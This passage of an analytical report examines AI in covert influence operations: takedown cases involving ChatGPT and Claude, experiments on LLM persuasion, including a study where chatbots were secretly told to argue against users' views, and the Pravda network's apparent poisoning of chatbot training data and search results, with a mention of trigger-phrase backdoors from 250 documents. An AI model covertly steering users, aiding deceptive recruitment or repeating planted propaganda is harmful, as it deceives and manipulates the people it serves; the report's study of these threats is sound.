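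It is unclear what the center did for the campaign against Ukraine. Its articles may have served as cover, as DC Weekly's filler did, or the operators may have been building its reputation for later use.

### The International Burke Institute

A less expensive front had come to light two months earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, whose website appeared in February 2025 and gave an address in Israel. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia and polemical reports on France, Germany, the United States and the EU.

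OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site attributed to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators sometimes got the authors wrong, crediting a Migration Policy Institute article co-written by Kate Hooper to a Kate Howell, whose page had a photo of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Other text on the site seems to be machine-translated from a Slavic language. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

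The operators used ChatGPT for short posts that promoted the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. None of the articles came from ChatGPT. The operators also had it make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey.

The social media posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI described no article in a real news outlet that resulted from the institute's work, so an impressive website was not enough by itself to get articles placed. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it, but OpenAI could not determine their connection to the operators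 in Russia.

Copying is a surprising choice for an operation with access to ChatGPT. The operators may have preferred footnoted, scholarly articles to anything a model would write, or they may have found copying easier. Either way, they do not seem to have been short of text.

### The Peruvian schools

Dark Clark's greatest success needed hardly any text. In their reports, the operators claimed to have done the following:

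1. In May 2026 they wrote to schools from a fake email address that purported to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.
2. Some schools did so and sent back photographs.
3. The operators got stories about the events into the Peruvian and Polish press.

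OpenAI found matching stories in Peru and Poland. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one such event at a school in Lima, so at least one school seems to have followed the instructions. In Poland, the coverage prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who expressed support for Bandera from entering the country.

OpenAI gave the operation its first Category Five because of the politician's response. Secondary Infektion's planted trade documents are in the same category, but Jeremy Corbyn unveiled them in the middle of a British general election, so far more people will have heard of them.

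The story also reached people who were ready to believe it. OpenAI wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles". The Polish article that NPR cites has a headline presenting Volodymyr Zelenskyy as continuing Bandera's work, and a publication that holds this view needed little persuading to believe the story. The politician may already have wanted such a ban. Nobody has measured whether the affair made any Pole or Peruvian think worse of Ukraine.

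In terms of the identity in the first section, the number of posts was tiny and the views per post were high. Teachers, reporters and a politician spread the material without knowing whom they were helping. A model might have polished the email's Spanish, but anyone who writes the language could have produced it in a few minutes. The valuable part was the idea, which required knowing that Peruvian schools would obey an official-looking message and that Polish readers would be angry about Bandera.

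### Fake recordings and official denials

Governments and fact-checkers responded to some of Dark Clark's other fakes. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes recordings in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In March, the fact-checker Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

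In May, during protests against Bolivia's government, the operators released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company. The speaker claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it.

Johnson treats denials like this as a sign that a story has become too big for officials to ignore. That is often true, but officials also consider how much damage a rumour could do. A government facing protests might well deny a rumour about the capital's water after only a few thousand people had heard it. Comparing views of the recording before and after the denial would show how far it had spread without the publicity from the denial.

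### Credit for other people's work

Dark Clark's operators also claimed responsibility for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warns against taking their claims of impact at face value. The Social Design Agency had inflated its results in the same way.

According to Lautman, Dark Clark's operators took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Earlier investigations had linked both to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the influence work of Yevgeny Prigozhin and his Wagner mercenary group. The operators' claims could be true if Dark Clark was part of Politology. Otherwise, they were taking credit for another group's work.

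Some evidence connects Dark Clark to Politology. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They may have been checking their own employer's press coverage, but people look up their competitors' coverage too. *Breached* (2026), by INPACT, which investigates Russian influence, describes a February investigation of 74 leaked documents that showed how others had taken control of Politology. According to Lautman, the new controller was Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. She also reports that INPACT later found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. Politology therefore used the same tools as Dark Clark, but so do millions of other organisations. OpenAI could not determine whether the same people were behind both.

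The Politology investigation is more informative about how operations get stories into news outlets. It identified over 60 Russian operatives, who recruited journalists and paid local media in Africa and Latin America to publish their stories. An operation that pays a local editor does not need a convincing writer, so a language model would save it very little.

### Invented authors

Operators who don't pay editors have to convince them to publish their articles. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote commentary for African news sites. OpenAI called the operation No Bell because one article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

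Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies" with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he exists. Neither Norway's national research database nor the university library has any record of him. His photo matches the profile picture of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian networking site for lawyers.

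The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, but several covered local concerns. Three accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to avoid export controls. The user also worked on articles about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. An African editor might have published these pieces just for their subject.

People still did some of the editing. The user sometimes pasted in a manager's Russian instructions, with detailed comments on the drafts. The user also asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to leave out em-dashes. A Ghanaian site published one article with a garbled sentence, left after someone deleted the dashes from ChatGPT's text.

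The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented authors, most or all of them presented as Western journalists. Its operators, who wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Persian, had it improve long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets had published or republished almost 100 articles under these names. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that more appeared after the US-Iran war began. OpenAI thought a commercial firm was probably doing the work for a client but could not identify either.

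The total of almost 100 covers different kinds of publication. NPR reports that one author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts in advance. The UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and later took down their author pages. Republished articles also count towards the total, so editors made fewer than 100 separate decisions to accept one.

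In July 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the *Daily Beast* exposed a network of invented Middle East commentators who praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line against Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Their articles had appeared in outlets including the *Washington Examiner*, Newsmax and the *Jerusalem Post*. The operators had stolen some of the profile photos and generated others with AI, but people must have written the articles.

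| Network | Invented authors | Articles | Outlets | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East commentators | At least 19 | More than 90 | 46 | About a year, to July 2020 |
| No Bell | 1 main byline | 53 | Various African news sites | Exposed in February 2026 |
| Bogus Bylines | 7 | Almost 100 | About 12 | July 2025 to October 2026 |

The 2020 network placed about seven or eight articles a month, and Bogus Bylines placed six or seven. The 2020 network also appeared in nearly four times as many outlets, some of them much better known. Language models have therefore not led to more placements than a capable human team could achieve in 2020. They may still have helped a weaker or smaller team do almost as well, since Bogus Bylines placed a similar number of articles with about a third as many authors. But fake authors are easy to invent, so the number of authors doesn't reliably indicate the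 number of staff.

### Whether placement reaches more people

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years and concluded from them that operations that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts.

The best evidence comes from operations that tried both social media posts and placed articles. Bogus Bylines also generated batches of comments in English and Persian. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that they cast Iran as standing up to unfair pressure, blamed the United States for the aggression and questioned whether Israel could be trusted as an ally. OpenAI found that the comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies, and rated them Category Two and the articles Category Four. No Bell's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers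 when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none, but Godsin's articles put the operation at the low end of Category Four. The network that defended the alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina showed the same pattern. Each operation used the same operators, budget and language model for both methods, so these cannot explain the difference in results.

However, part of the difference comes from the scale, which usually ranks a placed article above a popular tweet, regardless of which has more readers. A single article on a news site can put an operation in Category Four even if nobody reads it, while Rybar stayed in Category Three despite its widely viewed tweet.

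Only the publishers know how many people read the placed articles. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is weak evidence of how many people opened any one article. Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. The Burke Institute's Telegram channels, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, may have had more readers than many of Godsin's articles.

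Placing an article in a real news outlet has two advantages, however many people read it. Readers are more likely to trust an article that an editor seems to have chosen than a comment by a stranger. Articles also last longer. Within days, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts that had attacked Sanae Takaichi, but the Daily Kos posts were still online after OpenAI had exposed their author. OpenAI can ban the user who wrote an article but cannot remove the article.

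OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) concluded that the company's services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it had caught. Nimmo told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, getting content in front of people "in a way that seems credible". Operators can solve that problem by getting their content into real news outlets.

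None of the operations in that 2024 report rated above Category Two, but by October 2026 OpenAI had rated one Category Five. That operation used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, so better models are a less likely explanation for the higher rating than a change in who uses ChatGPT. More kinds of operators now use it, including experienced teams who already knew how to forge official letters and deal with journalists. These teams would have been just as successful in 2024, but OpenAI could not see them until they started using its models.

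### What the model contributed

Discussing the October cases with NPR, Linvill said the Russians were using AI "to create a shortcut and do less work", and that it helped to get them caught. He said AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it gave them English that legitimate outlets were willing to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have found it much harder to produce such English a few years earlier.

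His judgement of the Russians fits the evidence well. Dark Clark's forged email, paid researchers and false stories are all methods that predate language models, and OpenAI says the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Using ChatGPT saved the operators time on reports, but by describing their work to it, they told OpenAI about the center, the schools and the pay scales, most of which it could hardly have learned from public posts. The Burke Institute's operators made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when their promotional posts led investigators to the whole institute.

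The claim about the Iranians is harder to check. The operators behind the 2020 commentators wrote publishable opinion articles without a model, but nobody has publicly identified them, and they may have had native English speakers on staff. An Iranian contractor would have more trouble hiring one because of sanctions and the need for secrecy. A proper test would compare the share of pitches editors accepted before and after the Iranians began using ChatGPT, but no such figures are public.

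If a fluent writer needed a full day to improve each article and write the pitch, 100 articles would take 100 working days, or about a third of one person's time over 15 months. On that estimate, ChatGPT saved the operation part of one salary. But if the operators could not find a fluent writer they trusted, they might have placed far fewer articles without ChatGPT.

Language models can affect the reach of articles submitted to news outlets, as well as the cost of producing them. An editor reads an article before deciding whether to publish it, so clumsy English can stop it from reaching any readers. On X, an account's follower count matters much more, and Bogus Bylines' fluent comments still drew little response. Better writing should therefore help most where a person chooses what to publish mainly by reading it.

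The advantage may not last. If every contractor can send editors fluent articles, fluency will no longer suggest that the writer is genuine, and editors will have to rely on other signs, some of which are easy to check. A search of the Norwegian research database would have raised doubts about Godsin in a few minutes. Any of the seven Iranian authors would have had trouble passing a short video call, though live face-swapping software has made such calls less reliable. Dark Clark's center would have passed both checks because its researchers were real people, which may be why its operators thought the researchers were worth their salaries.

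## Persuasion experiments and what they imply for operations

Few of the operations described so far left any evidence of how their material affected readers. An editor's acceptance of an article shows only that the text was good enough to print. Experiments can measure the effect per view directly, because researchers choose who sees a message and ask everyone the same questions afterwards.

### Articles and repeated posts

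*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, that compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. Josh Goldstein, who also led the 2023 forecast, and his colleagues took six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three versions. Each of 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the topics and gave their opinion of the main claims of all six, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

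Among people who had not read about a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim. Excluding them raised agreement to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the result for the original propaganda. With better-written prompts, agreement was 46.4%.

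With better prompts and the best of the three articles on each topic, GPT-3 reached 52.7% and beat the original. But some of that lead is luck, because the researchers chose the best articles using respondents' answers, which an operator would not have when choosing.

The original articles were not hard to match, since they contained typos and grammatical errors and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. The DC Weekly survey had a similar result with better source material. Its lead researcher, Morgan Wack, told PsyPost in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the team was surprised to see no drop in persuasiveness. Together the two experiments suggest that a model can replace a propaganda writer with little or no loss of effect per view, but they give little reason to think it increases the effect.

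The 23-point jump from reading a single article also overstates how much people were persuaded. Most people have no opinion about Saudi money and the border wall, so someone who has just read about it may only be repeating the article.

The easiest way to flood a discussion is to paste the same text from many accounts. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether rewording the text works better. They collected copied messages from two American campaigns, #StopTheSteal (about the 2020 election) and #Plandemic (about a supposed plot behind Covid-19). They had GPT-3.5 reword the messages, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied, and showed each of 1,200 people copied posts, reworded posts or control posts.

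Repeating the claims in copied or reworded posts did not significantly change overall belief in them. In an exploratory analysis, the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans, who were already more likely to believe them, than among Democrats. The reworded posts also made people think that more of the public accepted the false story. The copied posts' effect on this perception was not significant, but it was estimated to be about 70% as large, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Copying the posts also made people less willing to share them, but rewording them did not.

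This evidence weakly supports the worry that swarms of personas could create a false consensus. It is less relevant to flooding, because an operator who wants to bury a subject doesn't need anyone to believe the posts. A test of flooding would measure whether people still find and discuss the subject.

The most likely benefit of rewording is that posts survive longer. X has said it would suppress duplicate posts, and the AI-text detectors that Dash and colleagues tried did poorly on the reworded posts. But platforms also find networks by when accounts post and how they were registered, which rewording doesn't change.

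### Conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Each person rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

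A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The reported differences imply that reading moved opinion by about 7 points and talking by about 10 or 11. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Some results count against the sales pitch of contractors such as GoLaxy, which promised to tailor messages to a profile of each target. Giving the models information about a participant's views, and in some tests their age, politics and other details, increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. The most effective instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect 27% larger than a plain instruction to be persuasive. But in the most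 persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's opinion most. Adding it to a small version of Llama 3.1 raised that model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operation that runs its own models, such as CopyCop, could copy the method. However, the predictor learned from 56,283 conversations in which researchers had measured the change in opinion. The known operators count posts, views and press coverage, so they would first have to survey the people they talk to.

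### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing models with people, including skilled persuaders, across 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. Ordinary online workers could earn only a £10 bonus for persuading, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In this table, the shift is the change in agreement compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

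| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top finishers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

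The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to match the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people rated it as more human.

A persona that answers a stranger with 300 words in under a second is obviously automated, so a covert operator has to give up much of the AI's advantage to pass as a person. Even so, a slowed-down model was as persuasive as coached debating champions, and its effect was about twice that of the ordinary online workers, who are a closer match for hired commentators.

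The effects also extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. But the size of the effect on opinions was a poor guide to the size of the effect on actions.

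Most of the change did not last. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

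### Eight weeks of covert steering

These researchers all arranged for people to encounter persuasive messages, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people use a chatbot for whatever they liked. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the assistants of 1,422 of these voters to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other voters kept the ordinary assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey, and about four-fifths took part.

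Covert steering moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a broader index of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

The 21-point figure is based on how many people switched between supporting and not supporting the payment. On the five-point scale participants used, the open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, about 12% of the scale's range. That is close to the roughly 13 points the AI achieved against the expert persuaders, so the experiments found similar effects from a conversation when one takes place.

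The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

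The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert group was also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Timing explains part of the gap between 1 and 21 points. The open group answered the survey immediately after the conversation, whereas the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people in the covert group who had an opening for the subject within the previous day, the effect was about three times as large, though still under a third of the open one. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening.

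The covert condition resembles a chatbot company steering its users more than a foreign influence operation. An operation has to hide who is behind a persona, but the persona can argue openly. Participants in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their views still shifted. The 1-point result therefore fits a persona that makes friends in a community and occasionally mentions politics, as the network run with Claude may have done. The 21-point result is a better starting point for estimating the effect of a persona that starts arguments, but only on people who would stay for the whole argument.

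### Why results outside the laboratory would be smaller

Researchers paid people to read or talk, and no operator has found a cheap way to get the same attention from strangers. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and only 4,423, about one in 1,100, enrolled, even though the study paid participants. Joining a three-month study is a bigger commitment than having one chat, so an operator might recruit a larger share. But people who choose to talk politics with strangers are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

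The share of people who talk to the model affects an operation's results far more than any plausible improvement in the model would. As a rough illustration, suppose an operation sends messages to a million people and one in 1,000 has a full conversation. If 21% of those 1,000 people change sides, as happened on basic income, the operation persuades 210 people. If the effect then fades as it did in the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, about 30 of them remain persuaded after several months. If one person in 50 talked instead, the operation would persuade 4,200 people, and about 600 would remain persuaded.

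Participants also heard only one side. In a real campaign, the other side answers, and people see far more ordinary news than posts from an operation, as they did with the Russian posts on Twitter in 2016. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views about it, and they expect smaller effects in prominent elections and on the divisive subjects that operations usually choose.

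Participants knew researchers were studying them, and many answered the same questions just before and just after a conversation, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. This can't explain everything, because people also gave away real money and a trace of the AI's effect remained months later. It is still a reason to treat the immediate figures as upper estimates.

Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them, because most people will go on consuming little political news. The field experiment, which Yamil Velez also worked on, supports that view for chatbots that wait for users to raise a subject. It doesn't test an operator who seeks out people already arguing about a subject.

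### The argument from conversation to operations

The worry that these experiments raise is an argument with two premises:

1. Language models can change people's minds in conversation.
2. Influence operations can use them to hold conversations.
3. Therefore, influence operations could become more effective.

The evidence for the first premise is good. The experiments covered several models, hundreds of political issues and tens of thousands of people, and the models were more persuasive than humans who had strong reason to try hard. The best models available now are newer than any of those tested. The main qualifications are that the effects fade and that a model posing as a person has to work more slowly.

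Operators could technically hold the same kind of conversations, since the models that talked to participants are also available to them. But most of what investigators have seen is one-way. The Burke Institute's operators had ChatGPT write promotional posts, and Rybar's users generated comments in batches. Sneer Review's operators did write replies, but to their own posts. OpenAI says its cases typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and these tools mostly carry messages outward.

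Only one of the nine influence operations described in Anthropic's 2026 report involved live conversations with real people. That was the MEK-linked network, which belonged to an exiled opposition group, not a state. Its members compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from about 52,000 archived messages, which was a lot of preparation for a small number of targets. Anthropic did not report whether anyone changed their mind.

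The closest case with a likely link to a state had a different purpose. Someone working in Chinese used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this was a contractor for China's state security services. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude:

- drafted the messages in Syrian dialect;
- translated the replies as they arrived;
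- played the part of an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing.

The operator offered money for information and did not try to change anyone's politics. But the case shows that a model can sustain a deceptive conversation in a language the operator doesn't speak. It also saved labour, since a traditional operation would have needed a skilled Arabic speaker throughout.

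So the second premise holds for small numbers of chosen people, but there is no public evidence yet that it holds for mass persuasion by a state. That absence is only moderately informative, because private messages leave no public trace and AI companies can't see the conversations that operators run on open-weight models. Still, an operation that talked to many thousands of strangers would probably leave complaints, screenshots and suspended accounts.

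If both premises hold, the conclusion still depends on how many people would talk and for how long. Operations are most likely to become more effective when a few conversations are enough, for example to win over a journalist, an activist or a local organiser. A government trying to sway a national electorate would still have to get millions of people to talk to its personas.

Several kinds of evidence would show that a state had begun to use models for persuasion in conversation:

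- An AI company finds an operator pasting in messages from many strangers and asking for replies that would change their views. The repeated exchange is the important part, because operators already ask for single replies.
- A platform finds long private conversations or reply threads between an operation's personas and real people. Investigators would need to confirm that the people were real, given how often operators talk to themselves.
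- Leaked plans set targets for conversations, or for changes in what people say they believe. The Social Design Agency's targets for 2026 counted texts, images, videos and posts.
- Leaked files show an operator training a model on past conversations to make it more persuasive.

None of this would show that the conversations worked. That would require comparing the people the personas contacted with similar people they didn't. An operator could do this more easily than any outsider, by choosing at random which targets to contact and surveying both groups under some pretext. A leaked file describing such a test would be the best sign that a state had moved from counting posts to measuring persuasion.

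## Propaganda written for chatbots: the Pravda network

If an operation can't get millions of people to talk to its personas, it could try to influence the chatbots those people already use. This goal wasn't possible before language models came into wide use. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that publish thousands of articles a day and have almost no human readers.

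### The sites and their readers

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates the network's launch to April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard counted 150 domains. About 40 are Russian-language sites named after Ukrainian cities and regions, and about 70 target Europe in languages including Czech, Irish and Finnish. Others cover themes such as NATO and Donald Trump.

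The sites only copy and machine-translate material from elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* lists the Russian news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti as the sources the sites mention most. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or 3.6 million a year. By November 2025 the total number of articles had passed six million, according to ISD's *Link by link* (2025).

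Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, while RT.com, the Russian state broadcaster's site, had 14.4 million. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each, and its X accounts averaged 23.

NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project infer from this mismatch that the articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project calls the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that large language models repeat it. The sites make their pages easy for machines to read by publishing full directories of them for web crawlers (programs that collect pages for search engines and archives) and using standard tricks for ranking higher in search results.

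The Pravda network started seven months before ChatGPT came out, so reaching chatbots can't have been its original purpose. Search tricks also help a site reach people through Google. Contractors paid by the article, as the Social Design Agency's quotas suggest some are, would also produce enormous numbers of articles that nobody reads. No leaked instruction from the network's managers has settled whether they are targeting chatbots. The clearest statement of intent came from John Mark Dougan of CopyCop, a separate operation, who told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

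### Training data and live search

An article can get into a chatbot's answers through the model's training data. Much of that data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects roughly two billion web pages a month. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from the network's main English site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure is around 0.002% of one month's crawl, but the share would be much higher among pages on a narrow subject, such as a minor Ukrainian official.

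Developers filter this text before they use it, so DFRLab also tested what had got through. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of an article to see whether it would continue the article word for word. The model almost exactly reproduced a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and a press release from CGTN, China's state broadcaster. It could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelganger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Little of the text from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, reached the archive, because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's program does not run.

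The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so nobody knows whether newer models have absorbed them. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data has "already been compromised". The evidence supports this conclusion for official state media, but not yet for the Pravda network.

DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, making it produce gibberish in response to a secret trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about Ukraine is harder, because its training data includes a vast number of accurate articles on the subject.

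The other way the network can reach chatbots is through live search. Many chatbots search the web for a question, read a few of the results and write an answer from them. An article can affect answers within hours of publication, and it stops doing so if the company running the chatbot blocks the site. Links from other websites help the network because pages with many links to them tend to rank higher in search results. ISD found that hundreds of outside pages link to the network, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors who used it as a source.

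Blocking the network's domains also helps with training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed those domains, and others under EU sanctions, from its training text. But the network keeps adding domains, and the outlets it copies still carry the same stories.

### Two audits with very different results

In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to generate misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to the network's articles. Volodymyr Zelenskyy had not banned Trump's Truth Social app, but when NewsGuard asked why he had, six of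 the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a far lower figure that April. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to the Pravda network, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

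Most of the gap seems to come from the prompts and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tested whether a chatbot would help a propagandist, which ordinary users don't ask it to do. NewsGuard also counted an answer that repeated a claim as misinformation even if the answer included a warning. It tested more chatbots, including less popular ones. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts in a test they ran almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, so companies had time to fix their chatbots' answers to those prompts.

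The audits agree much better on links to the network, at 12% and 8%. The widely quoted 33% measures how often chatbots repeated stories that the network had carried, wherever the chatbots found them, and some of those stories came from Storm-1516. In August 2025 NewsGuard's regular monitor found that chatbots repeated false claims in the news generally 35% of the time, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Chatbots were apparently about as likely to repeat other false stories as the Pravda network's.

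### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject has to use whatever it finds. All 34 links fit this explanation. Fourteen came in response to NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and 20 came in response to prompts that closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no links.

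They see this as evidence against grooming, since a network that wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of translating everything. That argument is weaker than the finding, because a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day covers obscure subjects without having to choose them. An invented story also creates its own void, because reporters don't write about events that never happened until somebody notices the lie. So data voids explain when the network's articles appear in chatbots' answers, but they don't show that its operators weren't hoping for that.

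A user receives one of these false stories only if they ask a narrow question about something few reliable outlets have covered and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. A working paper by Morgan Wack and others, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), also found more errors where there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones.

### The latest figures

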